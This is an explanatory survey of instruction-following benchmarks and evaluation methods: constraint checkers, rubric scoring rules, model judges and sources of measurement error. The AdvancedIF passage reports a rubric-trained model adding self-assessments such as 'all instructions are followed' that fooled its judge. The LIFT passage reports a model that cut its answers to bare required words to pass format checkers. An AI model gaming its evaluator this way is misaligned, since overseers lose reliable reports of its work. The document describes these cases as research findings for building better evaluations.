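Some instructions are difficult because instruction tuning has taught the model to do the opposite. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, looked for habits that tuning data tend to reinforce, such as adding comments to code, and wrote instructions against them. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, of eight types:

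- pointing out that a question is faulty, for example when none of its answer options is right
- including deliberate mistakes, such as a set number of typos
- writing code without comments
- avoiding familiar layouts, such as giving ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraphs
- answering some questions wrongly on purpose
- solving a familiar-looking problem that doesn't need the usual method
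- adapting to an instruction that changes partway through
- answering from a text that contradicts known facts

Despite the name, the scoring differs from IFEval's in that model judges decide whether each response is right, with a separate judge and prompt for each type. After tuning this procedure, the researchers measured its accuracy at 98% against human experts.

On the English questions, o3 scored 75.7% and GPT-5 scored 73.7%. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 40.3%. It ranked 5th of 15 models on IFEval but 15th on this test. The reasoning version scored 54.2% in English and 70.6% in Chinese, so model size alone doesn't fix the weakness.

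The average covers very different abilities. The non-reasoning Qwen3-235B followed instructions to write code without comments 85% of the time, but followed instructions to give wrong answers only 22% of the time. Some questions also test more than instruction following. In one, the model has to work out how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days and notice, without being told to check, that all four totals offered are wrong. The benchmark's paper doesn't claim that the instructions are useful in themselves, and compares them to IQ test questions, which people rarely meet in daily life.

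### More constraints and different positions

Accuracy also falls when a prompt contains many constraints, even if the model can follow each one on its own. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes IFScale, a study in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords. The strongest models' accuracy held steady up to a point and then fell more sharply.

How fast accuracy falls as a prompt adds constraints depends on which constraints it combines. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given one constraint at a time, always added a title, used quotation marks and avoided commas when asked, but met a paragraph count 87% of the time, a sentence count 73% of the time and a specific character count 62% of the time. If successes were independent, GPT-4o would always meet the first three constraints together, but would meet the last three together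 only about 39% of the time (0.87 × 0.73 × 0.62).

Constraints can also interfere with each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, measured the conflict between constraints in prompts with up to ten constraints and found that it was an important reason for the fall in performance. The tenant's 120-word limit is easy to meet on its own, but harder when the letter also has to cover the boiler, the dates, two earlier complaints and the cost of a heater.

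Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, measured compliance with 21 practical constraints in 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, reviews, FAQ entries and internal memos. Each prompt had between 1 and 20 constraints. Programs checked formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure, and GPT-4o-mini judged the rest. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
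|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond in JSON, a data format | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Put the body into lists with dashes | 99 | 66 | 42 | 34 | 7 |
| Keep paragraphs short | 88 | 82 | 64 | 62 | 87 |
| Reach a set level of readability | 81 | 60 | 54 | 68 | 42 |
| Avoid unsupported superlatives | 69 | 75 | 71 | 79 | 66 |

A single average would not show the range in the second row. Purpura and colleagues also found that nearly all the models had more difficulty reaching the readability target when keywords were required, and that compliance dropped for nearly all of them once a prompt had more than 15 constraints.

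The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed constraints early in the list more reliably than late ones, while Mixtral, Claude and Gemini did better on later ones. For Claude and Gemini, compliance rose sharply at position 19 and fell abruptly at position 20.

The advantage of early positions may be smaller than it looks. Every prompt has a first constraint, but only prompts with 20 constraints have a twentieth. Late constraints therefore come only from long lists, which lower compliance regardless of position. List length can't explain why Mixtral, Claude and Gemini did better on later constraints, so the evidence for a position effect is more convincing for those models.

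### Overfitting or harder constraints?

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores that most models have overfitted to IFEval's constraints, learning those types rather than a general skill. The experiment with value ranges supports this conclusion, because changing only the numbers used in training lowered the score on an unchanged test. The comparison with DPO also supports it, because most of the advantage of reinforcement learning disappeared on new constraints.

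But IFBench's constraints are also harder. The researchers deliberately included challenging ones, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, which would be difficult for most people too. GPT-4o's success rate ranges from 62% to 100% even across familiar constraint types, so a benchmark with more counting constraints and fewer title constraints would give lower scores without any overfitting.

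Results for models that reason first also suggest that difficulty matters. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the original Llama 3.1 8B, without prior instruction tuning, using a prompt that told it to think before answering. It scored 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench. After training with the checkers, Tülu 3 8B, which is built on the same Llama model, scored higher on IFEval, at 92.2%, but almost ten points lower on IFBench. Reasoning may have helped with the harder constraints, and Tülu's earlier tuning could also have left it with narrower habits. This comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

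Both explanations are probably partly right, so the gap between the benchmarks overstates overfitting. A fairer way to measure it would be to train one copy of a model on half of the constraint types and a second copy on the other half, then test both on all the types. Each type would then be familiar to one copy and new to the other, while its difficulty would be the same for both.

The same doubt now applies to IFBench's scores. Its 58 constraint types and their checkers have been public since 2025, so a model that scores 83% in 2026 may have become better at following new constraints, or it may have been trained on these 58.

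## Can each requirement of a realistic request be judged separately?

A program that counts words can't check whether the landlord letter is polite, and a judge comparing two whole letters may overlook a broken word limit. Rubric evaluation combines the two methods by splitting a request into a list of yes-or-no criteria, called a rubric or checklist. A program or a model judge checks each criterion, and the evaluator combines the verdicts into a score. WildBench also gives its judge a checklist, but the judge reaches one overall verdict on the response instead of a separate verdict on each criterion.

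### One letter, five criteria

Suppose the tenant now types, "Write to my landlord about the broken heating and politely ask for a repair. Stay under 120 words and end with 'Kind regards'." The model writes a courteous 90-word letter that describes the cold flat and ends correctly, but never asks for a repair.

| Criterion | Checker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the response a letter to the landlord about the broken heating? | Model judge | Yes |
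| 2. Does the letter ask for a repair? | Model judge | No |
| 3. Is the request for a repair polite? | Model judge | Yes |
| 4. Is the letter under 120 words? | Program | Yes |
| 5. Does it end with "Kind regards"? | Program | Yes |

The first criterion covers the request itself, which IFEval's checkers don't test. The third verdict is debatable. The letter would get a yes if judged only on its tone, but it contains no request that could be polite or rude.

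### How to combine the verdicts

The simplest rule is to count the criteria that a model meets. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, do this across a whole benchmark of 500 instructions and 2,250 criteria:

share of requirements met = (sum of all r_ij) / (sum of all m_i)

Here r_ij is 1 if the response to instruction i meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and m_i is the number of criteria for instruction i. The landlord letter meets four of its five criteria, or 0.8. A near miss counts as 0. If a prompt asks for ten hotel reviews of one sentence each and one review has two sentences, the response fails the length criterion.

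Under this rule, an instruction with eight criteria counts four times as much as one with two. *CFBench* (2024) instead calculates the share of criteria met on each instruction and then averages those shares. If a model meets one of two criteria on one instruction and all eight on another, it scores 9/10, or 90%, by the first method and (50% + 100%)/2, or 75%, by the second.

A stricter rule, like IFEval's prompt-level accuracy, gives credit only when a response meets everything. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, use both kinds of score. They start with a simple instruction, such as a request for five films, and add one constraint at a time. The films must first be Chinese, then also date from before 1990. Level n has n added constraints, up to five. For m instructions at level n:

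soft satisfaction rate = (sum of all s_ij) / (m × n)

hard satisfaction rate = (sum over all instructions of s_i1 × s_i2 × … × s_in) / m

Each s_ij is 1 or 0, so a single failure makes the whole product 0. The landlord letter would score 0.8 on a soft rate over its five criteria and 0 on a hard rate.

Jiang and colleagues also count how many levels in a row a model satisfies, starting from level 1. A model that satisfies levels 1, 2 and 4 but fails level 3 scores 2. In their tests, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 averaged about 3. For open-ended requests, the judge receives every earlier version of the instruction, which helps it identify the constraint added at each level.

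Neither rule deals with the debatable verdict on politeness. ComplexBench, a benchmark from 2024 that, as Xu and colleagues describe it, builds instructions from structures such as chains and selections, fails a criterion if one it depends on fails:

final verdict on j = r_j × (the verdicts on all criteria that j depends on)

Criterion 3 depends on criterion 2, so it fails too, and the letter's score drops to 3/5, or 0.6. The same five verdicts give 0.8, 0.6 or 0, depending on the scoring rule.

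None of these rules lets an evaluator mark some criteria as more important than others. CFBench's third measure does this by dividing the criteria into primary and secondary ones. A response that meets all the primary criteria scores 0.5 + 0.5 × A, where A is its average on the secondary criteria. It passes if its score is above 0.8, which requires meeting more than 60% of the secondary criteria. The threshold is based on feedback about what users tolerate. OpenAI's o1-preview met 87.0% of CFBench's constraints but met every constraint in only 63.4% of instructions. On the third measure, it scored 71.8%.

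### Do narrower questions produce more agreement?

Qin and colleagues tested this with three experts, who judged the responses of five models to 50 instructions. The experts first graded each response from 1 to 5, then answered the yes-or-no questions. To compare the methods, the researchers converted both sets of scores into verdicts on which model in a pair was better, or whether they tied. Agreement among the experts, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.284 for the overall grades and 0.532 for the yes-or-no questions.

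The experts had already read every response when they reached the criteria, which may account for some of the improvement. The overall grades came first because answering detailed questions could have influenced them. Even with criteria, agreement was only moderate. One of the questions is whether a questionnaire would be helpful for hotel guests writing reviews, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people define "helpful" differently. Splitting a request isolates a subjective question like this, but people can still disagree about the answer.

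The experts' work on these 50 instructions took 24 hours and cost an estimated $1,416. Crowdworkers cost $187.50 and agreed with the experts' majority answer 84% of the time. GPT-4 cost $19.40, finished in an hour and agreed with the majority 89% of the time, which explains why nearly all later rubric benchmarks use model judges.

### Rubrics written by experts

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, avoids model-written material altogether. Experts working for Surge, a data company, wrote all 1,645 prompts. They also wrote the rubrics for their own prompts, with up to 20 criteria each, and other people then reviewed the rubrics over several rounds. For prompts with several turns, the experts held a real conversation with a model before writing the final request.

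A rubric from the project's training data shows how detailed the criteria can be. The user asked for a guide to hikes in the Ozarks. The rubric's seven criteria include whether the response recommends five to eight hikes, orders them by duration and replaces two trails from the previous turn. One response met six of the seven. The user wanted headers that were bold, italic and underlined, but the response only made them bold. AdvancedIF would count this response as a failure, because its score is the percentage of responses that meet every criterion.

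The benchmark has three categories. The scores in the table are percentages for models that reasoned before answering.

| Category | Prompts | Average criteria | Average turns | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex single requests | 402 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 86.9 | 83.4 | 75.9 |
| Instructions from earlier turns | 736 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 73.9 | 73.3 | 61.8 |
| System prompts | 507 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 53.8 |
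| Average of the three | – | – | – | 77.9 | 74.7 | 63.8 |

All three models did worse on prompts with instructions from earlier turns than on single requests. The prompts with earlier instructions have fewer criteria, so the number of criteria can't explain the difference. System prompts have more turns and more criteria, so it is harder to tell what makes them difficult. These scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the experts kept only prompts on which a model had already failed.

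The judge is OpenAI's o3-mini. To test it, He and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on a held-out set of responses. Its F1 score was 0.723, compared with 0.515 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.728 for a version of Maverick trained as a judge. The labels came from data collected to train that version, not from AdvancedIF, so they support the benchmark's scores only indirectly.

An all-or-nothing score magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that a response meets, a perfect response to a prompt with seven criteria fails about 13% of the time (1 − 0.98^7). GPT-5 failed 13.1% of the single requests, so the judge's errors could account for some of those failures. When a judge instead overlooks a broken constraint, the score rises.

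A response can also mislead a model judge by claiming to meet the requirements. When He and colleagues used rubrics as a training signal, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and these misled the judge. They fixed this by adding two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as self-evaluation and one against unfinished responses. Such remarks don't affect a program that counts words, although a model can exploit that kind of program in other ways, as the previous section described.

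### Separate scores for programs and rubrics

ComplexIF, the 2026 benchmark from Xu and colleagues, gives each model two scores. The verifiable split has 1,245 conversations, each with four to ten user turns and one to three IFBench constraints that programs check. The first constraint is in the opening message, and any others come later. The model writes only the final response, which must meet every constraint.

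The rubric split has 1,471 conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them by moving AdvancedIF prompts to new topics and writing new criteria, a median of six per task. Programs check about a fifth of the criteria, such as whether a response includes an emoji, and model judges check the rest. For both splits, Xu and colleagues gave a strong model up to eight attempts at each task and kept the task only if at least one attempt met every criterion.

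| Result for 14 models | Verifiable split | Rubric split |
|---|---|---|
| Individual criteria met, on average | 37.5% | 90.6% |
| Tasks with every criterion met, weakest model | 11.9% | 53.0% |
| Tasks with every criterion met, best model | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

IFBench's constraints are deliberately hard. For example, one requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. The criteria in the rubric split are closer to what people usually ask for, so the table doesn't show that models generally find tone and content easier than form.

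A rubric can catch omissions that a judge notices only by reading the answer, as one failure by Gemini 3.1 Pro shows. The system prompt told it to act as a social media strategist whose knowledge ended in early 2023, and to acknowledge this limit when asked about later trends. The user asked which hashtags were popular in June 2024, and Gemini answered confidently with what it called the latest advice. It met five of the six criteria, including keeping the playful tone, suggesting hashtags and using an emoji, but it never mentioned the limit.

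The models rank similarly on the two splits, with a correlation of 0.92, but a different model comes first on each. Claude Opus 4.6's lead on the rubric split may partly come from the choice of tasks, since Xu and colleagues used only tasks it had already solved at least once. Judge bias is a less likely reason, because the model also came first with GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B as judges. The comparison between proprietary and open models is also uneven, because the proprietary models reasoned before answering and only one of the open models did. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on the verifiable split, close to the proprietary models.

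Tasks became harder mainly because models had to meet several constraints at once. On the verifiable split, the average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three, but the share of individual constraints met didn't fall. Conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten turns, and models met constraints from the first message as often as recent ones. *SEQUOR* (2026), which uses 50-turn conversations, did find a decline.

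### Constraints on parts of a document

A constraint may apply to only part of a response. The tenant, for example, might want a polite opening paragraph followed by a list of dates. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIFT-Bench, which is built around such constraints. Most of its 784 tasks give the model a topic and an outline, then attach constraints to individual sections. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must describe the first official tournament, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. The evaluator checks these constraints against that section alone.

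Programs check language, word counts, capital letters and emojis, while Gemma 4 31B judges the content, tables, lists and code. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score, and meeting the other constraints counts for 90%. For comparison, 180 "flat" tasks have no outline, and their constraints apply to the whole response. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for five of the 17 models.

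| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models did better when constraints applied to individual sections than when they applied to the whole response, although the section tasks have far more constraints in total. Among tasks with at most ten constraints, all but one of the models compared still did significantly worse with whole-response constraints. Some of this difference could come from conflicting constraints, since the system that generated the tasks doesn't check for them. By contrast, GPT-5 nano's score for a section fell as Goldstein and colleagues added constraints elsewhere in the document, even when the number of constraints on that section stayed the same.

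Attaching constraints to sections also helps the judge. People labelled 305 pairs of a criterion and a response, and found that the response failed the criterion in 78 of them. Gemma caught 10 of these failures when it was given the full prompt and the whole document, and 33 when it was given only the relevant part. Its F1 score, averaged over passes and failures, rose from 0.54 to 0.73. It still missed more than half of the failures, so the near-perfect scores in the first column are probably somewhat too high.

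Because most of the score covers content, a response that meets only the format constraints scores poorly. This matters when the evaluation is used for training. After Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, whose checkers don't take the request into account, the model's median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5, and some answers were little more than the required words. Training on their own tasks didn't have this effect.

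### Rules for agents

An agent's instructions can be much longer than a user's request, and they come from several sources. A coding agent may have a system prompt from its developer, a project file with the team's conventions, tool descriptions, reusable skills, and a message from the user. AgentIF, a benchmark from 2025, scores agents on individual rules. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) report that AgentIF covers two of these sources and doesn't control for what an agent would do without the rule. Harness-IF covers all five and adds that control.

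Harness-IF has 60 coding tasks, such as fixing a bug or updating a web page, each with 25 to 35 rules spread across the sources. A rule might require a short summary at the end or forbid leaving temporary files behind. The evaluator examines the agent's actions and the files it produced, then marks each rule as passed, failed or not applicable. For example, a rule about changes to a configuration file doesn't apply if the agent had no reason to change one. Across the benchmark, 256 rules received verdicts.

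Harness-IF also handles dependent rules differently from ComplexBench. If one missing file would make an agent fail several rules, Huang and colleagues count one failure and exclude the rest. Under this method, the landlord letter would score 3/4, because it contains no repair request whose politeness could be judged.

As with unseen tasks, a model may pass without using the instruction. For example, an agent that always runs the tests after changing code will satisfy a rule that requires doing so. To find rules that go against an agent's habits, Huang and colleagues ran nine models on tasks with the rule left out and recorded what they did. They labelled the remaining rules by hand or from earlier annotations.

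The 12 models in the main test followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of all applicable rules, with Claude Opus 4.7 highest. They followed between 66.1% and 78.6% of the rules that went against default behaviour. Every model did worse on these rules than overall, by 5.8 percentage points on average. These rules make up just over half of the verdicts, so the models did about 12 points worse on them than on the other rules, on average.

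In most failures (77.1%), an agent didn't do something a rule required, but this is mainly because most rules require an action. Agents broke these rules only slightly more often (23.8%) than rules that forbid or limit something (20.8%).

A smaller experiment put contradictory rules in two places to see which rule agents followed. Across nine older models, system prompts, project files and user messages had equal priority on average, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. The experiment used only four pairs of rules, all about style, and three of the nine models didn't follow this order exactly.

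### Who writes the criteria, and what do they leave out?

Two careful people can split the same request into different criteria. If an evaluator treats "politely ask for a repair" as one criterion instead of two, the same landlord letter meets three out of four criteria instead of four out of five, and its share falls from 0.8 to 0.75.

Rubrics are expensive for experts to write, so many projects have models write them. In *XIFBench* (2025), GPT-4o extracts the criteria from each instruction and sorts them by type, and two people check a 10% sample. He et al. trained a model on thousands of expert rubrics, then compared the criteria it wrote for other prompts with the experts' own. The F1 score was 0.790, up from 0.639 before training, so even the trained model missed some of the experts' criteria or added others.

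Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, automate the whole process for any prompt. A model turns the instruction into a logical formula, which can include conditions such as "if the reader is a child, use short sentences". It then writes a short program for each constraint that code can decide and a judging prompt for each remaining constraint. A solver combines the verdicts according to the formula. This method was more accurate than asking a model to judge the whole response, but Su and colleagues note that a verdict on something like tone still depends on the judging model.

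A rubric also covers only what its writer thought of. If the model invents a detail in the landlord letter, such as three weeks without heat, its score on the five criteria above doesn't drop. Qin and colleagues list truthfulness and harmlessness among the things InFoBench doesn't measure, and AdvancedIF's writers deliberately avoided prompts that also test factual accuracy. An evaluator who anticipated the problem could add a criterion against invented facts.

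Some benchmarks deliberately leave out subjective requirements. SEQUOR tested each candidate constraint with 100 different tasks and kept it only if every judge considered it satisfiable, non-trivial and non-subjective in at least 70% of them. This makes the verdicts more consistent, but it may exclude requests for tone or style that matter to users. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges, keeps borderline cases and adds a third label, "partial". For example, a letter that ends "I hope you can look into this" might partly meet a requirement to ask for a repair, but with a yes-or-no rubric the judge would have to mark the requirement as either met or unmet.

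### How much the judge changes the score

ComplexIF's rubric scores depend on the judge. With the same responses, the 14 models passed an average of 68.1% of rubric tasks when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 93% to 95% of the individual criteria that needed a judge. Much of this agreement could be chance, because responses met about 90% of these criteria, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only between 0.53 and 0.64. Because one rejected criterion fails a whole task, a few disagreements can move the score by several points.

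Agreement was much lower for Harness-IF, where a model judge contributes to nearly 87% of the verdicts. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of 200 verdicts from GPT-5.2. Both gave a definite answer in 116 cases and agreed on 62.1% of them, with a kappa of only 0.163. The sample was balanced across types of rule, so it may not represent the whole benchmark. The exact scores depend on the judge, but the drop on rules that go against default behaviour does not, since it also appeared in verdicts from programs alone, where it averaged 13.1 points.

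Judges still overlook broken constraints when given one criterion at a time, as IF-RewardBench also found. Xu and colleagues recommend using programs wherever a program can decide whether a constraint is met, and comparing rubric scores only between models scored by the same judge. Two papers with different judges could report rubric scores of 68% and 61% for the same set of responses.

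## How finely and how repeatably does each family measure?

Switching judges can change a rubric score by seven points even when the responses stay the same. A new sample of prompts, a second run or a different copy of the checking code can also change a score when the model hasn't changed. The table compares what is scored in each kind of test and what a second team would have to keep fixed to reproduce the result.

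| Kind of test | Unit scored | What a failure shows | What to keep fixed | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks (Super-NaturalInstructions) | One answer | The answer shares few words with the reference | Training split, prompt format, references, scoring code | Up to 11,900 English answers, almost free to score |
| User-style requests, human judges (AlpacaFarm) | One comparison | The judge preferred the other response | Prompts, opponent, raters and their guidelines | $242 for 805 prompts |
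| User-style requests, model judge (Arena-Hard) | One comparison | The judge preferred the other response | Prompts, opponent, judge version and its prompt | About $20 for 500 prompts |
| Checkable constraints (IFEval) | One constraint | Which constraint the response broke | Prompts, checker code, choice of score | 541 responses, almost free to score |
| Rubrics (InFoBench) | One criterion | Which requirement the judge considered unmet | Criteria, judge version, rule for combining verdicts | $19.40 for 50 instructions and five models, with GPT-4 as judge |

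Every row also requires the same version of the tested model and the same settings for generating responses. The prices are from 2023 and 2024 and cover only the judging.

### Sampling error

IFEval's 541 prompts are a sample of the many that its creators could have written, and another 541 would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the likely size of this error. If a model passes a share p of n independent prompts:

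standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

The standard error of GPT-4's 77% on IFEval's 541 prompts is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 541) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 73.5% to 80.5%.

A difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If two models answer separate samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), about 1.4 times the error of one score. The last two columns of the next table give the smallest lead, in points, that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

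| Test | Prompts | Score | Standard error | Lead needed, separate prompts | Lead needed, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 77% | 1.8 | 5.0 | about 3.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 50% | 1.8 | 4.9 | about 3.5 |
| IFBench | 300 | 45% | 2.9 | 8.0 | about 5.6 |

IFBench can therefore easily separate Microsoft's model from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 19 points lower, but it can't separate two models whose scores differ by one prompt. In *Eureka* (2024), the strongest models from each developer each met every constraint in 80% to 82% of IFEval's prompts, a range too narrow for IFEval to rank them.

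### Two models, the same prompts

The last column is lower because models tend to find the same prompts difficult. If a sample happens to contain many hard prompts, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. Miller's formula for a paired comparison, in which both models answer the same prompts, subtracts this shared part:

SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

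Here r is the prompt-by-prompt correlation between the two models' results. If the models have equal standard errors and r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference equals that of a single score. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the standard error of the difference was usually roughly this size. The last column applies this rule of thumb, but Wang's main examples come from coding and mathematics, so the figures for instruction following are estimates.

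An evaluator who has the result for each prompt doesn't need the estimate. Suppose model A passes 416 of IFEval's prompts and model B passes 435, a lead of 3.5 points. If B alone passes 39 prompts and A alone passes 20, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points and the lead is significant. If those counts are 80 and 61, the lead is still 19 prompts, but the standard error is 2.2 points and chance could explain it. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a leaderboard publishes only the two totals.

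Even a prompt-by-prompt comparison could not show that GPT-5's two-prompt lead on the corrected IFEval is more than chance. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the second-best model failed every prompt GPT-5 failed and two more. But if two equally good models disagreed on only two prompts, one or the other would win both half the time.

Confirming a small lead takes many prompts because halving the standard error requires four times as many. By the same rule of thumb, confirming a one-point lead at 77% would take about 6,800 prompts, over twelve times as many as IFEval has. Showing that a model's win rate is 51% and not 50% would take about 9,600 comparisons, which would cost about $2,900 at the rate AlpacaFarm paid its human annotators.

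### Thousands of examples, 119 tasks

The English test in Super-NaturalInstructions looks far more precise than IFEval because it has up to 100 examples from each of 119 tasks. If each answer were either right or wrong and a model got 60% right, the standard error over 11,900 independent examples would be 0.45 percentage points.

But the examples aren't independent. A model that misreads the definition of a task may fail all 100 examples of it, and the last 99 failures then add little evidence about how it would handle another task. Miller's correction adds up how far results within a group move together. When all groups are the same size, it simplifies to:

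clustered standard error = standard error × √( 1 + (m − 1) × ρ )

The group size m is 100 here, and ρ is the correlation between results within a task. If ρ is 0.2, an assumed value, the standard error rises from 0.45 to 2.0 points, and the 11,900 examples provide as much evidence about new tasks as 572 independent ones. If a model always got either all or none of a task's examples right, they would provide the same evidence as 119 independent examples.

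More examples per task therefore improve precision only slightly. With the same assumed correlation, testing only 20 examples per task, as Wang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, raises the standard error from 2.0 to 2.2 points. Adding tasks would help much more, especially tasks of new types.

The small error of 0.45 points would be appropriate only for predicting how the model would do on new examples of the same 119 tasks.

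The correction is large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages. Multi-IF also includes translations of the same conversations, and IFEval++ has 5,410 prompts in only 541 groups of variants, so both need a similar correction.

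### The effect of the prompt format

Sampling error assumes that the test itself stays the same, but two papers can use the same 119 tasks and present them differently. In the original Super-NaturalInstructions results, each prompt contained a definition and two solved examples. Wang, Kordi and colleagues later used the definition alone. The ROUGE-L scores were:

| Model | Definition and two examples | Definition only |
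|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct (11 billion parameters) | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 | 6.8 |
| T0 | 32.3 | 33.1 |
| T5, without instruction tuning | 30.2 | 25.7 |

Tk-Instruct loses 16 points, far more than sampling error could explain. GPT-3 falls from well above T0 to well below it. With only a definition, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text that ran on too long, and ROUGE-L penalises the extra words.

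The two columns come from different papers, so something besides the prompt may have changed. Only the prompt changed in a test of one 3-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues trained with definitions and two examples. It scored 54.3 when the test prompts had the same format and 42.1 when they had only definitions. Given this 12-point drop, the prompt probably caused most of the larger model's 16-point drop.

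Rewording alone can matter much less. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt.

### Repeated runs

Scores also vary between runs with identical prompts. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran seven models 16 times each on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. The standard deviation of a model's scores was 0.8 to 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 to 1.8 on Arena-Hard. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's best AlpacaEval run was 8.6 points above its worst, so publishing only the best run could inflate a score here, as on Chatbot Arena.

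With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, Qwen2-7B scored 23.7 on Arena-Hard and Llama-3-8B scored 23.5. With random sampling, the order reversed: Qwen2-7B averaged 16.1 and Llama-3-8B averaged 18.4.

Averaging several runs reduces the error that comes from random variation in the model's answers. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Averaging two runs then removes a third of the total variance, and averaging four removes half. More runs can remove at most two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Under these assumptions, four runs would reduce IFBench's standard error from 2.9 to about 2.0 points.

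Setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero makes answers more repeatable but can increase the variance that comes from the choice of questions. At zero, a model always gets right a true-or-false question that it would otherwise answer correctly 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one that it would otherwise answer correctly 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this triples the variance from the choice of questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. He recommends leaving the temperature alone unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting.

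Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed reduced variation for many models. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested agents on long tasks and found that variation between runs never fell at temperature zero and sometimes rose. A small early difference may have more chances to change the outcome of a long task.

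### Hardware, software and hidden text

These differences can start with how computers round the results of calculations, which depends on the hardware and on how the software groups requests. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that users often can't control the hardware.

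The software that runs the model can have a larger effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) ran the same five models with six programs, using greedy decoding and the same type of processor. One model scored 78.5% on GSM8K's word problems with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. Most gaps were much smaller, and the models usually ranked in the same order across programs. The study didn't test instruction following, but some programs produced much shorter outputs, which could affect whether models meet length constraints.

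Some systems also insert the current date into the system prompt, where a user may never see it. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that changing only this date moved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU slightly more than changing the type of processor or the numerical precision did.

### Different tests under one name

Scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different code. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of MMLU and found that they gave very different scores and changed the ranking of models.

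IFEval has similar problems. The version in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests published by the UK government, runs on a modified copy of the original code. Dong and colleagues corrected 49 prompts before using the benchmark, so their scores come from a slightly different test than the original scores.

Sometimes the reported scores differ even though the underlying results are the same. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a forum user couldn't find a model's published IFEval score of 25.19 in the detailed results, which gave strict accuracy as 18.48% by prompt and 31.89% by constraint. The published score is the average of the two, but the rules the user had consulted didn't mention averaging.

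Other discrepancies remain unexplained. In *Ifeval score 55 on inst-level loose-accuracy*, Jamesunnc reports a score of about 55 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, while its developer reported 83.9. The same script gave a plausible 90 for Llama 3.1 70B. The checker may have counted QwQ's reasoning as part of its response, which would break many limits on length and format. This is a single user's report, and no reply to the post settles the cause.

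### Replacing the judge

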